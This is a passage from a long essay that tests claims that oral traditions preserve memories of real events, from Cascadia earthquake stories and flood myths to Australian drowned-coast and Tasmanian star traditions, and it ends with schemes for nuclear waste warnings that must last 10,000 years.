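One of the nine came from Louis Nookmis, a chief of the Huu-ay-aht First Nation on Vancouver Island, who told it in 1964 at the age of 84. He learned it from his great-grandfather, who was born around 1800 and placed the events four generations before his own time. If a generation lasts between 15 and 40 years, the events happened between 1640 (1800 − 4 × 40) and 1740 (1800 − 4 × 15).

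The midpoints of the nine ranges average 1690, or 1701 without the earliest and the latest. Ludwin and colleagues, who knew the true date before they started, call this remarkably consistent with it, but the match is partly luck. The midpoints run from about 1557 to 1747, and with so much scatter an average of nine could easily miss by 20 years. Eight of the nine ranges also include 1730, when a tsunami from South America reached Japan, and four of the stories mention a flood without shaking, which would fit a tsunami from a distant earthquake.

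Henige thinks a maximum age of 100 is unrealistic, and objects that accounts of supposedly the same event can lie seven or more generations apart. Two of the nine stories date the origin of the same ceremonial mask, which is associated with earthquakes. One places it about 12 generations before 1936, and the other places it five generations before a woman who was over 80 in 1950.

The content of the stories is better evidence than the arithmetic. In Nookmis's account, the land shook at night and a big wave then destroyed the people of Pachena Bay. Those at "House-Up-Against-Hill" survived because they were on high ground. Noah's flood has no earthquake, so missionaries are an unlikely source. Scientists can't have been the source either, because in 1964 they did not yet know that Cascadia produced such earthquakes. Archaeologists have since found villages on this coast that sank, flooded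 and were left empty after 1700.

Nookmis told the story soon after the Alaskan earthquake of 1964, whose tsunami struck Vancouver Island at night. That could have influenced his account, but the Alaskan tsunami came from far away, without the violent local shaking he described. Other people had also mentioned an earthquake at night. Families on this coast most likely remembered the 1700 disaster for up to 264 years, well beyond Henige's limit.

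Some traditions also kept the practical lesson. In a story from northern California, the elders tell the young people to run for high ground after an earthquake. They spend a cold night in the hills and come back to find that the sea has washed their village away.

Many other stories on this coast describe a fight between the supernatural beings Thunderbird and Whale, during which the earth shakes and the waters rise. Hakai Magazine's *The Great Quake and the Great Drowning* reports that Alan McMillan and Ian Hutchinson found stories that are probably about earthquakes before 1700. This is possible, since at least seven great earthquakes struck in the last 3,500 years and people were carving Thunderbird and Whale long before 1700. But a story that would fit any of these earthquakes can't be dated to a particular one, and repeated earthquakes could have kept renewing it.

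### The island of Kuwae

Until the fifteenth century, Epi and Tongoa in central Vanuatu seem to have been parts of one large island, Kuwae. An eruption destroyed the land between them and left an undersea crater. In *Lords of the Sea*, Ballard (2019) counts about 70 recorded versions of the two main local stories about the eruption.

In the first story, a young man called Tombuk is tricked into sleeping with his mother. He gets a magic lizard from an uncle on the nearby volcano of Lopevi and buries it under a tree on Kuwae. He then invites his enemies to a feast and bursts a row of pigs' bladders, setting off a stronger earthquake each time. Many people flee by canoe. When he bursts the final bladder, the ground erupts, and a great wave swamps the last canoes to leave.

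In the second story, an old woman survives in a cave and a young man inside a hollow log drum. A chief from another island adopts them. When the young man grows up, he becomes the first person to settle on Tongoa, the new island, and takes the title Ti Tongoa.

A missionary published a version of the story in 1890, before geologists found the crater in the 1970s. The order of events is realistic, with growing earthquakes followed by an explosion and a tsunami. People also remember the names of villages and canoe landings on the lost coast. Archaeologists whom local people guided to old sites on Tongoa found pottery beneath the volcanic debris and graves above it.

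However, islanders could have inferred some of this. The cliffs of Tongoa expose thick layers of debris with broken pots underneath, and a small volcano in the crater has emerged from the sea at least six times since the 1870s. An observant islander could have concluded that a large eruption once buried a village. It would have been harder to guess that the two islands had been one, or which islands the survivors fled to.

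The date is also less secure than the one for Cascadia. Geologists first put the eruption at about 1425, then moved it to 1452 to match a layer of volcanic sulphate in Antarctic ice. Ballard calls this circular, because others then cited the ice as evidence for the eruption. Henderson, Bedford and colleagues, in *Uncovering Vanuatu's Volcanic Past Through Multidisciplinary Research*, still place it in the mid-fifteenth century. Henige notes other estimates from 1540 to 1685. Even if the latest were right, people would have kept the story for about 205 years by 1890.

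The genealogies are too imprecise to establish the date. One count gives 22 generations since people resettled Tongoa. Counting back from the mid-1990s puts the resettlement at about 1450 if a generation is 25 years, but at about 1560 if it is 20 years and about 1340 if it is 30.

The islanders had strong practical reasons to remember. On Tongoa and its neighbours, men inherit chiefly titles that carry rights to land, and a claimant has to know who held the title before him. Ballard reports lists of 48 to 52 successive holders for at least four senior titles, trained songmasters who look after the histories, and stone shrines to earlier chiefs. On Efate, farther south, clan membership, inherited through the mother, traditionally showed who owned what, and genealogies go back only five or six generations. Because the two systems existed side by side, this contrast is good evidence that people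 remember what their rights depend on.

The same rights also give people a reason to alter the story. In *The Lizard in the Volcano*, Ballard explains that people tell these stories to account for the eruption's origin and to support particular positions in the present, not to date it. This may be why the stories give less attention to the eruption than to the insult before it and the resettlement afterwards. Listeners could still learn from the first story to leave the island by canoe when a series of earthquakes grows stronger.

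### Mount Mazama and the crater lake

Claims of much greater age usually involve a landmark that people can still see. For example, Nunn, in *A dramatic volcano eruption changed lives in Fiji 2,500 years ago*, believes that the people of Ono island, who can still see the volcano Nabukelevu, have told of one of its eruptions for about 100 generations. But Nabukelevu erupted at least three times after people reached Fiji, so the story might come from a later eruption.

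Mount Mazama in Oregon erupted about 7,600 years ago and collapsed, leaving a basin that now holds Crater Lake. In 1865 an old Klamath man called Lalek told a young soldier, William Colvig, how it happened. Llao, the chief of the world below, stood on the mountain and fought Skell, the chief of the world above, who stood on Mount Shasta to the south. They threw red-hot rocks at each other and fire covered the land. Finally the mountain fell in on Llao, and rain filled the hole.

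People could have seen the eruption. Archaeologists found sandals under Mazama ash in a cave at Fort Rock, roughly 100 kilometres away. The story also includes the volcano's collapse, which is less obvious than an explosion. An article in the anthropology magazine Sapiens cites the story as a memory that lasted 7,600 years, and attributes such survival to specialised story-keepers and relative isolation.

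Henige finds that the story's history is much shorter. It is missing from Leslie Spier's 1930 study of the Klamath, and later writers depend on Colvig's account. Nobody has shown that it was written down soon after Europeans arrived, and Henige thinks it may have been 50 or 60 years later. The fur traders who had met the Klamath by 1826 could hardly have taught them that the mountain collapsed, because geologists had not worked this out yet. But geologists had published the idea by 1902, so it matters a great deal when the story was written down.

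Even if every word came from Lalek, the lake could have inspired the story. Crater Lake lies in a ring of cliffs on top of a broad, pumice-covered mountain, and a small volcanic cone rises from the water. Other volcanoes in the same range erupted within the last few centuries, so people knew what eruptions looked like. Someone who saw the slopes rise towards a missing summit might well conclude the summit had fallen in, much as Aboriginal Australians explained some craters by falling meteors.

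The Klamath would probably tell of a battle with fire and a collapsing mountain whether they remembered the eruption or were explaining the lake. The match therefore does little to change the odds that the story is a memory, which start low because it would have had to pass through 300 generations. The story could still be a memory, but it is poor evidence that memories can last that long. A story that described a buried or drowned feature nobody could see would be a much stronger test.

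### Many flood stories from one source

Some of the most famous flood stories are versions of each other, so they are not independent evidence of one enormous flood, though people often infer such a flood from how widespread the stories are.

The Babylonian poem *Atrahasis* survives on clay tablets from the seventeenth century BC. The gods find humans too noisy and decide to drown them, but the god Enki secretly warns a man called Atrahasis to build a boat. He takes his family and animals aboard, survives a storm of seven days and makes an offering to the hungry gods. In a related Sumerian version, the hero is named Ziusudra.

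Later scribes put the story into the *Epic of Gilgamesh*. They called the survivor Utnapishtim, but in places the text still uses Atrahasis, his name in their source. His boat comes to rest on a mountain, and he sends out a dove, a swallow and a raven to look for dry land.

In Genesis, Noah also receives a divine warning, builds a boat, saves the animals, lands on a mountain, sends out a raven and a dove, and makes a sacrifice whose smell pleases God. Experiencing a flood wouldn't by itself lead two peoples to tell of birds being sent out from a boat, so Genesis almost certainly draws on some form of the Mesopotamian story. Judeans had opportunities to learn it, since archaeologists have found a piece of *Gilgamesh* from the fourteenth century BC at Megiddo, in what is now Israel, and many Judeans lived in exile in Babylonia in the sixth century BC.

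If ten people independently describe a flood, and each account is twice as likely if the flood happened as if it didn't, together they multiply the odds that it happened by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds only double. *Atrahasis*, *Gilgamesh* and Genesis are not independent, so together they count as little more than one account. The many later stories that people adapted from Genesis after missionaries taught it to them aren't independent either.

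Other peoples surely developed flood stories of their own, and because rivers and seas flood in most places where people live, these stories may be true accounts of different floods. Even within Mesopotamia, archaeologists have found thick flood deposits at Ur and Shuruppak that differ in age by several centuries.

### The Black Sea and the Yellow River

In the late 1990s the geologists William Ryan and Walter Pitman proposed that the story of Noah originated in a flood at the Black Sea. They argued that the sea had been a lake far below its present level until about 7,600 years ago, when the rising Mediterranean broke through the Bosporus. In their account, salt water flooded a huge area of inhabited shore, and refugees carried the memory to Mesopotamia.

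Other geologists disagree about how fast and how far the water rose. Some found signs that the Black Sea was already flowing out through the Bosporus before the supposed flood. In 2009 Liviu Giosan and colleagues used old deposits of the Danube delta to estimate that the lake stood only about 30 metres below today's sea level, which would allow a rise of perhaps five to ten metres. Henige adds that Ryan and Pitman simply assumed that people could remember the event for so long.

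The story doesn't fit the event well either. Atrahasis and Noah face a storm, then the water goes down and people return to their land, but the water in the Black Sea never went down. People would also have had to pass on the memory for about 4,000 years, or 160 generations, before anyone wrote down *Atrahasis*. Floods on the Tigris and Euphrates are a much simpler explanation for the story.

In China's great flood legend, the hero Yu succeeds where his father failed by digging channels to lead the water away, and he founds the Xia dynasty. In 2016 Wu Qinglong and colleagues linked the legend to a real flood on the upper Yellow River. They argued that a landslide had dammed the river at Jishi Gorge for six to nine months before the dam burst. They dated the flood to about 1920 BC from the bones of three children at Lajia, a village downstream where an earthquake had destroyed homes shortly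 before the flood.

Several researchers objected the following year, arguing that the sediment at Lajia came from local mudflows and questioning the date. The gorge is also some 2,000 kilometres from the lower Yellow River plain, where later texts set much of Yu's work. A burst dam causes a flood lasting days, but Yu and his father struggle with theirs for many years. Wu and colleagues suggest that the surge broke the river's natural banks and caused years of flooding downstream, but this needs evidence from the plain.

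The earliest known inscription about Yu's work dates from about 900 BC, so the memory would have had to last roughly 1,000 years, or 40 generations. That is a shorter time than the Black Sea proposal requires. But the Yellow River has flooded so often that a legend about controlling it could have arisen without any exceptional flood.

### Dating folktales by language trees

Researchers can also estimate a story's age without linking it to an event. In *Comparative phylogenetic analyses uncover the ancient roots of Indo-European folktales* (2016), Sara Graça da Silva and Jamshid Tehrani borrowed a method that biologists use to infer which features an extinct ancestor had. Most languages of Europe, Iran and northern India descend from Proto-Indo-European, and linguists have arranged them in a family tree. If related peoples tell the same tale, their common ancestors may have told it too.

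Da Silva and Tehrani recorded which of 275 magical folktales occurred among 50 Indo-European-speaking peoples. They then tested whether each tale's distribution followed the language tree, and whether contact between neighbours could explain it instead. This left 76 tales. For each one, they used a statistical model to estimate the probability that people told it at each branching point of the tree.

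The tale most likely to date from the oldest point was "The Smith and the Devil". A smith makes a bargain with an evil being in exchange for the power to stick any objects together. He uses it to fix the being to a tree or something else immovable, and so escapes his side of the bargain. The researchers traced this plot to Proto-Indo-European, perhaps 6,000 years, or 240 generations, ago.

The folklorist John Lindow objected that speakers of Proto-Indo-European seem to have had few words for metalworking and perhaps none for a smith. If so, the tale in its present form must be younger. Julien d'Huy and other critics of similar studies point out that the standard index of folktales covers Europe much better than Asia, so a tale may be missing only because nobody collected it. Neighbouring peoples also borrow each other's stories, which is hard to detect if they did so long ago and have since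 moved apart. Ruth Bottigheimer argues that many fairy tales spread through printed books from the sixteenth century onwards.

Even if the estimate is right, it dates only the plot of a story. Nobody supposes that a real smith trapped the devil, and the story describes nothing that geologists could check. People may have kept telling it because the trick is satisfying, so its age is weak evidence of how long they would remember practical information, such as the path to a safe hill.

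## Australian stories of drowned coasts

Crater Lake is a poor test of memory because the Klamath could always see it. Some Aboriginal Australian groups tell of places that are now hidden under the sea. About 20,000 years ago, ice sheets held so much water that the sea was roughly 125 metres lower than today, and Australia, New Guinea and Tasmania were one landmass. The melting ice flooded almost a quarter of this landmass before the sea settled near its present level about 7,000 years ago.

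Nunn and Reid argue that people watched the sea cover the coasts and that their descendants were still describing it when Europeans began to write the stories down. If so, the stories lasted about 290 to 520 generations. Nunn and Reid say that most scholars think the memory of an event lasts 500 to 800 years at most.

People would certainly have noticed the sea rising. According to one estimate, it advanced a kilometre inland every 15 years in the Great Australian Bight, or more than three kilometres in 50 years of adult life. On the flattest northern plains, it may have advanced five kilometres in a year.

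### Turning a story into a date

Nunn and Reid gathered stories from 21 places around the mainland coast. For each place, they used charts of the sea floor to work out how much lower the sea would have to be for the story to be true. They then looked up when the sea had last stood at that level, using a published reconstruction of past sea levels around Australia.

In a story about Kangaroo Island, off South Australia, an ancestral being called Ngurunderi chases his two runaway wives along the mainland coast and sees them crossing to the island on foot. He makes the sea rise and drown them. The women become the small islands now called The Pages, and the sea never recedes. In some versions they cross a strip of land, and in others a line of boulders where people could walk or wade.

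The channel they crossed, Backstairs Passage, is now 13.5 kilometres wide and more than 30 metres deep. People could probably have crossed it without boats when the sea was 32 metres lower than today, and it would have been dry when the sea was 35 metres lower. The sea last stood between those two levels from 10,950 to 10,080 years ago, so if the story describes something people saw, it must be at least that old.

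| Place | How much lower the sea would have to be | When it last stood there (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Cape Chatham | 55–60 m | 11,730–13,070 |
| Cairns | 30–65 m | 9,960–13,310 |
| Kangaroo Island | 32–35 m | 10,080–10,950 |
| Fowler's Bay | 10–50 m | 7,990–12,460 |
| Port Phillip Bay | 8–12 m | 7,820–9,300 |
| Brue Reef | 4–10 m | 7,250–9,140 |
| Moreton and North Stradbroke Islands | 2–8 m | Recent |
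| Bremer Bay | 0–3 m | Recent |

The paper's abstract gives an overall range of 7,250 to 13,070 years, but the table gives an upper limit of 13,310 years for Cairns. Two places are marked "Recent" because their stories could be true without any change in sea level.

The range of possible dates is wide when a story gives no exact location. In a story from Fowler's Bay, two brothers fight over a skin waterbag, and the water that pours out becomes the sea. The story does not indicate where the old shore was, so the possible dates span nearly 4,500 years.

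The method also can't distinguish a memory from an invention. The sea around Australia was last much lower than today more than 7,000 years ago, so the method gives an age of more than 7,000 years to any story in which people walk across what is now a deep channel, even if somebody made it up in 1850. The dates are right only if the stories are memories, and Nunn and Reid need other arguments to show that they are.

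### Why so many similar stories?

Nunn and Reid's main argument is that people all around the coast tell essentially the same story, with details that fit the local geography. If only a few neighbouring groups told it, it might have come from a single event or one imaginative storyteller. Nunn and Reid add that they know of no Aboriginal story in which the sea falls and exposes new land.

They also point out that, unlike Noah's flood, the sea in these stories never goes down again. Missionaries are therefore an unlikely source.

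The number of stories is evidence of a real memory only if each story is more likely when people remembered the flooding than when they didn't. If each is 20% more likely, 21 independent stories multiply the odds of a real memory by about 46 (1.2²¹). But if people who live opposite an island are just as likely to invent such a story as to remember one, all 21 together leave the odds unchanged.

It seems quite likely that people invented these stories. The tide covers and uncovers sandbars twice a day, and storms cut through beaches, so someone who has seen this could easily imagine that an island was once part of the mainland. People have less reason to imagine that dry land was once sea, which may be why nobody tells of a vanished sea. Nunn and Reid, however, think people are more likely to invent a change where the sea has fallen, because it leaves visible traces of the old seabed.

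The stories may not be independent either. In the Spencer Gulf story, a giant kangaroo cuts a trench with a magic bone and the sea rushes in. People tell nearly the same story about the Gulf of Carpentaria, on the other side of the continent. Either Aboriginal groups passed it along or writers of popular books of legends did. The Long Now Foundation's *10,000 years of oral narrative* mentions independent invention and the spread of a single story as alternatives that researchers need to weigh.

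Most of the stories also describe a sudden disaster, such as a storm or a great wave, but on average the sea rose only about a centimetre a year, or some 60 centimetres in a long adult life. It could still have broken suddenly over a low ridge, or a storm could have flooded land that the rising sea had already made vulnerable. Storytellers could also have turned a gradual rise into a sudden flood to make a better story.

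### Port Phillip Bay

Port Phillip Bay, the large shallow bay at Melbourne, shows how wrong a date can be. In 1859 a witness told a committee of the colony's parliament that local Aboriginal people described the bay as a former kangaroo ground. They said the river Yarra had once run all the way to the bay's narrow entrance, and then the sea broke in. In another account, men could cross the bay with dry feet until a hurricane came and the earth sank.

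The sea-level method gives these stories an age of 7,820 to 9,300 years. But the bay seems to have dried out again much later. *Did Port Phillip Bay nearly dry up* (Holdgate, Wagstaff and Gallagher, 2011) describes winding channels on the bay floor, up to 100 metres wide and 5 metres deep, that look like river beds. They lie above older, buried channels from the ice age. The researchers think the bay was largely dry between about 2,800 and 1,000 years ago, probably because sand blocked the entrance and the water behind it evaporated.

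Old shell heaps on the shore fit this explanation. Near the entrance, people gathered shellfish almost continuously for 6,000 years. Farther up the bay, the heaps date only from the last thousand years or so, after the sea had returned.

Nunn and Reid accept that most of the Port Phillip stories may describe this later flood, and note that these stories are unusually plain, with few supernatural details. A memory of it would have lasted about 900 years, or 36 generations, before the 1859 hearing. That would still be remarkable, and slightly beyond the usual limit, but it is less than an eighth of the age the sea-level method gives.

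Oyster Harbour, in Western Australia, also has a narrow entrance that sand could have blocked. Nunn and Reid acknowledge this, but in their table they still date its story to between 7,250 and 8,870 years ago.

People may have seen the passage between Moreton and North Stradbroke Islands, off Brisbane, widen within living memory. The islands are mostly sand and keep changing shape. An old woman called Mary Ann said that in her parents' day, the passage was so narrow that people could talk across it. People there also tell of a man who used a magic shell to call up a wind that blew the islands apart. Without her testimony and the shifting sand, the shell story would look much like the supposedly ancient stories from other coasts.

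### What people could work out from the landscape

People can correctly explain how a place formed without having seen it happen, as they did with some ancient meteorite craters. *Dawes Review 5* (2016), a survey of Aboriginal astronomy, gives the example of Wolfe Creek, a 300,000-year-old crater in Western Australia.

The survey also describes how Duane Hamacher and Ray Norris looked for stories of falling rocks or stars around four Australian craters that formed after people arrived. They found some, but also many in areas with no known impact. A story that matches a crater is therefore weak evidence by itself that people witnessed the impact.

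*Recorded Accounts of Meteoritic Events in the Oral Traditions of Indigenous Australians* (2014) argues that people saw the meteorite impact that formed the Henbury craters in central Australia a few thousand years ago. Elders there forbade young people to go near the craters, and several similar accounts date from a ten-year period ending in the 1930s. Scientists were interested in the site by then and could have influenced the accounts, although the paper found no evidence that they did.

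Researchers could make the same comparison for coasts by collecting stories about islands that people could once have walked to and islands that have always been surrounded by deep water. If people tell of lost land bridges equally often for both kinds of island, they are probably explaining what they see. If they tell of them more often for islands that really were connected, that would be strong evidence of memory. Nobody appears to have done this. Nunn and Reid started from stories about flooding, so their collection can't show how often people tell such stories about places that never flooded.

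Stories about drowned places that nobody can see are harder to explain as guesses. The Indindji told of Mudaga, a lost island with trees, and placed it halfway between Fitzroy Island and the mainland near Cairns. The paper identifies the tree as a species that grows only in Tasmania, so someone must have confused two trees. The Indindji also called Fitzroy Island by a name meaning "lower arm", because they said it was once part of a promontory. Other stories from the area place the old shore at the edge of the Great Barrier Reef, which is roughly where it was during the ice age.

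People on the Goulburn Islands, in northern Australia, have names for two islands that have disappeared. Researchers have linked them to a shoal about 20 kilometres away, under 9 to 11 metres of water. Fishermen could have found the shoal and imagined it was once an island. That explanation is less likely for Mudaga if no shoal marks the spot. A survey of the sea floor could show whether there was ever a hill where Mudaga is said to have been, and cores might even contain pollen from its trees.

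### Who wrote the stories down?

All the stories in the collection were written down after the British arrived in 1788. About half came directly from Aboriginal informants, and Europeans relayed the rest. Davidson, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Oral Tradition, History, and Archaeohistory of Indigenous Australia*, discuss the uncertainty such intermediaries create and note that Indigenous people seldom speak directly in the written sources.

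Nunn and Reid reply that many of the collectors were curious and careful. James Dawson, who published in 1881, learned to avoid leading questions because people anxious to please him would agree with whatever he suggested. For many places several independent versions agree, but some, including Oyster Harbour and the Gippsland coast, have only one.

The date of recording matters because once geologists had worked out that the sea had risen, Aboriginal people could read about it. The Botany Bay story reached print in 2012, from a Dharawal woman who had heard it from her mother. Dick Roughsey, a Lardil storyteller from the Wellesley Islands in the Gulf of Carpentaria, published an autobiography in 1971. In it he explains that the islands were a peninsula until a seagull woman dragged her raft back and forth across it. Roughsey presented this as his own people's explanation, and he probably did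 learn it from them. But he already knew the scientific account when he wrote, because he also mentions that geologists attributed the separation to a big flood about 12,000 years ago.

### Ngurunderi's journey

The early record of the Kangaroo Island story is stronger, because missionaries published versions of it in 1846 and 1873, when few people had heard of ice-age seas. In the 1873 version, Ngurunderi orders the waters to rise in a "terrible flood". However, the descriptions of the land link quoted in *Island tales* (Nunn and Cook, 2022) come from publications of 1930, 1967 and 1989. The 1930 description goes back to David Unaipon, a Ngarrindjeri preacher and inventor who read widely in science. The story's date depends on the land link, so it matters whether the earliest tellers described it or only a flood.

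The crossing is one episode in a much longer story. Milerum, a Tanganekald man, gave the anthropologist Norman Tindale a version that Aboriginal Living Languages reprints from a 1936 newspaper. In it, Ngurunderi chases a giant Murray cod down the river, and the fish creates the bends as it tries to escape. According to a school textbook quoted in AustLit's *Ngurunderi*, the story was public, children learned it young, and each group knew the events in its own territory best. When a story is told publicly, many people can teach it, but each group can also develop its own part.

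The anthropologist Philip Clarke compared the recorded versions in *Myth as History?* (1995) and warned against treating them as a record of real events. Earlier scholars had read the journey as the history of a migration down the Murray. Clarke stressed how much the story varied between tellers and how closely it was tied to the landscape and social relations they knew. In that kind of reading, the story explains why an island lies offshore and who belongs to which stretch of coast. Kangaroo Island called for an explanation because people on the mainland could see it, but nobody was living there when Europeans arrived.

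Nunn, Luebbers and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Holocene human–environment interactions using ancient narratives*, took the opposite approach. Working with the Ngarrindjeri Aboriginal Corporation, they dated three parts of the journey separately:

| Part of the story | Estimated age (years) |
|---|---|
| Ngurunderi walks along a continuous coastal barrier 170 km long | More than 6,700 |
| He meets or creates islands off the Fleurieu Peninsula | 6,800–10,400 |
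| People cross Backstairs Passage on foot before it floods | 10,100–11,000 |

This study examines one region more carefully than the original survey could, and the researchers had much better evidence of how the coast changed. But it has the same weakness, because they estimated when each scene could have happened without showing that anyone remembered it. If the ages are right, the story also has one man travel through landscapes that may have existed thousands of years apart. Tellers must then have reworked it substantially, which makes it harder to assume that they didn't change the land bridge.

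Researchers can also find a real event to match almost any striking detail if they look widely enough. In one version, Ngurunderi sees a great fire under the sea. Nunn and Cook suggest this could be a memory of volcanoes 320 kilometres away. They concede that their dates have many possible sources of error and call them crude minimum ages.

### Tasmania and the southern star

In 2023 a team that included Hamacher and Nunn claimed that stories from Tasmania were more than 12,000 years old. Their evidence comes mainly from the journals of George Augustus Robinson. The colonial government employed him in the 1830s to persuade Aboriginal Tasmanians, or Palawa, to surrender, and later to remove them from their land. Palawa who travelled with him said that their ancestors had come by land from the far north, before the sea formed and made their home an island. They also spoke of a bright southern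 star called Moinee.

In *Rising seas and a great southern star*, Hamacher, Lehman and colleagues (2023) estimate from the depth of the sea floor that the land bridge between Tasmania and the mainland was only five kilometres wide 12,700 years ago and had disappeared less than 300 years later. They identify Moinee as Canopus, the second-brightest star in the night sky. They report that a Palawa elder laid two spears in the sand and drew other stars to show that Moinee was near the south celestial pole, the point around which the southern sky appears to turn. No bright star is near the pole today, but Canopus was close to it 14,000 years ago.

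The University of Melbourne's *Tasmanian Aboriginal oral traditions among the oldest recorded narratives* quotes Nunn as saying that the story survived more than 400 generations. At 25 years per generation, 12,000 years is 480 generations. This would be extraordinary for a population of a few thousand, which according to Henrich was too small to keep the skill of making bone tools.

The story has one advantage over those from the mainland. Tasmania was cut off for most of that time, so its people could hardly have borrowed the story from mainland groups before Europeans came. However, they could have worked it out from the islands in the strait between Tasmania and the mainland. Europeans could also have influenced it. By the 1830s the Palawa had known European seal hunters for decades, and Robinson, a religious man, discussed beliefs with them.

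The identification of the star is much less certain. Gantevoort, Hamacher and Lischick (2016) had already studied the same journals in *Reconstructing the Star Knowledge of Aboriginal Tasmanians*. In the Palawa creation story, Moinee has a younger brother, Droemerdeene, who stands in the sky between him and their parents, the Sun and the Moon. The editor of Robinson's journals identified Droemerdeene as Canopus, as did a Bruny Island man in a telling published in 2011. If they are right, Moinee is another star and the date no longer follows.

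Gantevoort and colleagues preferred to identify Moinee with Canopus and his brother with Sirius. These are the two brightest stars in the night sky, and Sirius lies about halfway between Canopus and the Sun's yearly path. In 1831 Bruny Islanders pointed out the brothers east of Orion's Belt, which also roughly fits this pair. But the researchers called the identification uncertain and mentioned Achernar and Fomalhaut as another possible pair. Robinson's notes on the stars are often confusing. In one entry, Mars is the foot of an ancestor, although Mars moves from one constellation to another.

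Robinson wrote in his journals that Moinee "comes out of the sea", which fits the recent sky better than the ancient one. In southern Tasmania, a star's lowest height above the horizon is about 43 degrees minus its distance from the pole. Canopus is now about 37 degrees from the pole, so it sinks to about 6 degrees and could seem to rise from the water. When it was 10 degrees from the pole, it never dropped below 33 degrees. The phrase may, however, be purely mythical.

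### Are there two independent lines of evidence?

Hamacher and colleagues say that the land bridge and the star independently support an age of more than 12,000 years for the story. The two scientific dates are independent because one comes from the sea floor and the other from astronomy. How strongly their agreement supports that age depends on how narrow a range of dates the astronomy gives.

The celestial pole moves in a circle about once every 26,000 years. The circle has a radius of about 24 degrees, and Canopus lies about 14 degrees from its centre. The star's distance *d* from the pole therefore varies from 10 degrees (24 − 14) to 38 degrees (24 + 14), according to the formula

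cos *d* = cos 14° cos 24° + sin 14° sin 24° cos θ

where θ is how far the pole has moved around its circle since it was closest to Canopus. For *d* to be 15 degrees, θ must be about 36 degrees, which takes the pole 2,600 years. Canopus was therefore within 15 degrees of the pole from about 16,600 to 11,400 years ago.

This period covers the flooding of the land bridge, but it lasts 5,200 years, a fifth of the whole cycle, so a random date would fall within it one time in five. The match can therefore multiply the odds that the story preserves a real memory by five at most, and by less if the researchers could have chosen among several stars. The match also depends on the date of the flood. In 2016 Gantevoort and colleagues put Tasmania's separation at about 8,000 years ago, when Canopus was about 26 degrees from the pole. This newer date is probably better because it is based on a closer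 study of the sea floor.

Both stories also reached us through Robinson, so his misunderstandings could have affected both. If someone identifies the star as Canopus because Canopus was near the pole when the land bridge flooded, the star is no longer independent evidence. The spear map would be the best evidence if an astronomer who knew nothing of the land bridge could identify its stars, but it would still have to show a position near the pole that no other bright star fits.

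### How far back does Aboriginal history reach?

In *The brief reach of history and the limitation of recall* (2006), the anthropologist Basil Sansom reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that Aboriginal societies deliberately keep historical recall short. He was writing about native title, the Australian law under which groups claim land by showing that they have continued their traditions since the British took control. Sansom thought that this evidence had to come from records or experts, because for Aboriginal witnesses the start of British control already belonged to time immemorial.

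In his account, people edit out past departures from custom, so their present way of life seems to have always existed. He contrasts them with feuding peoples, who inherit grudges and blood debts that give them a reason to remember who did what to whom. If events from about 1800 had already lost their place in time, it is hard to see how people could keep an accurate account of events from 8000 BC.

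Nunn and Reid cite Sansom and agree that some memories fade quickly, but they argue that people would take more care over knowledge they needed to survive, such as the location of a hidden waterhole. This argument doesn't apply well to drowned coasts, because nobody needs to know where the coast was 10,000 years ago. Their better argument is that landowning families deliberately taught and checked such stories.

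Sansom's argument also applies less to myths than to ordinary history. A group could forget its great-grandparents' quarrels while carefully repeating what an ancestral being did at a certain bay. If a real flood became part of such a story early on, the memory of it might last. But the story would not preserve the flood's date, and people would have no way to tell the flood from something that never happened.

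The owners of a story must also have stayed in contact with the place, or at least kept talking about it. *Marine transgression and the creation of Yorke Peninsula/Guuranda, South Australia* (Roberts, Mollenmans and Rigney, 2019) compares the traditions of the Narungga people with detailed maps of the rising sea in Spencer Gulf. It finds strong agreement about the first flooding, the creation of the northern gulf and the formation of some islands. It also points out that Nunn and Reid used only two versions of one Narungga story. The paper's Narungga authors include the elder Lester-Irabinna Rigney, who told the National Indigenous Times that his ancestors had passed these stories down.

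Archaeologists have since dated seven sites on and near Wardang Island, which the rising sea cut off from the Narungga mainland between about 8,500 and 7,400 years ago. *Burgiyana and Waraldi* reports that people used the area about 8,000 years ago, but finds a possible gap in occupation from 7,600 to 4,200 years ago, or about 136 generations. With only 18 dates, the gap may just mean that nobody has found sites from that period yet, and the sea may have destroyed some of them. If people did leave, they could have kept telling the story elsewhere, as Nunn and Cook suggest for the Wellesley Islands. Or the people who came back may have invented the story to explain the island.

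## Warning people ten thousand years ahead about nuclear waste

Since the early 1980s, people who plan nuclear waste repositories have tried to pass a warning on to people 10,000 years in the future. If Nunn and Reid are right, people have remembered changes to a coastline for about that long without anyone planning it. The repository planners' work is the best-documented attempt to design a tradition, although nobody alive today will find out whether it succeeds.

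Regulators set a planning period of 10,000 years for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico, which holds waste from making nuclear weapons in tunnels 657 metres down in a bed of salt. The waste will still be dangerous when that period ends. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so roughly 75% of it will remain. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, Vedic reciters have kept their text for perhaps 3,200, and no state has lasted anywhere near 10,000.

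The planners mainly wanted to stop people from drilling into the waste by accident. This is a real possibility at WIPP, because companies extract oil and potash nearby.

### A message that people would keep rewriting

In 1980 the US Department of Energy set up a task force on the problem. One of its consultants was Thomas Sebeok of Indiana University, a specialist in semiotics, the study of signs. He gave his recommendations in *Communication Measures to Bridge Ten Millennia* (1984). An earlier version, *Pandora's Box* (Sebeok, 1982), explains the reasoning in more detail.

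Sebeok divided signs into three kinds and argued that each can fail:

- **Symbols**, such as words, mean something only to people who have learned the convention. Most English speakers can't read the English of a thousand years ago.
- **Icons** look like what they represent, but viewers may misread them. Sebeok printed a drawing of a crowd that could be either fighting or dancing.
- **Indexes** have a physical connection to what they represent. His example was a tiny box of nuclear waste attached to a marker, which would mean little to a visitor who couldn't detect radiation.

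He recommended using all three together, so that people who misunderstood one might still understand another. But he expected even a mixed message to become unreadable eventually, so he also proposed a relay. The first message would use modern English and familiar pictures, and would be meant for only the next three generations. Another message beside it would ask people to rewrite the warning about 250 years later and to pass on the same request. (Sebeok counts about 300 generations in 10,000 years, which makes three generations only about 100 years, and he doesn't explain the difference.)

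At intervals of 250 years, people would have to renew the message about 40 times. If each renewal has a 90% chance of happening and one failure ends the relay, it has only a 1.5% chance of lasting (0.9⁴⁰). However, people could leave the old message in place, and someone could still translate it after a missed renewal. Suppose the relay fails only if people miss two renewals in a row. The chance *aₙ* of getting through *n* renewals is then

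*aₙ* = 0.9*aₙ₋₁* + 0.09*aₙ₋₂*, with *a₀* = *a₁* = 1

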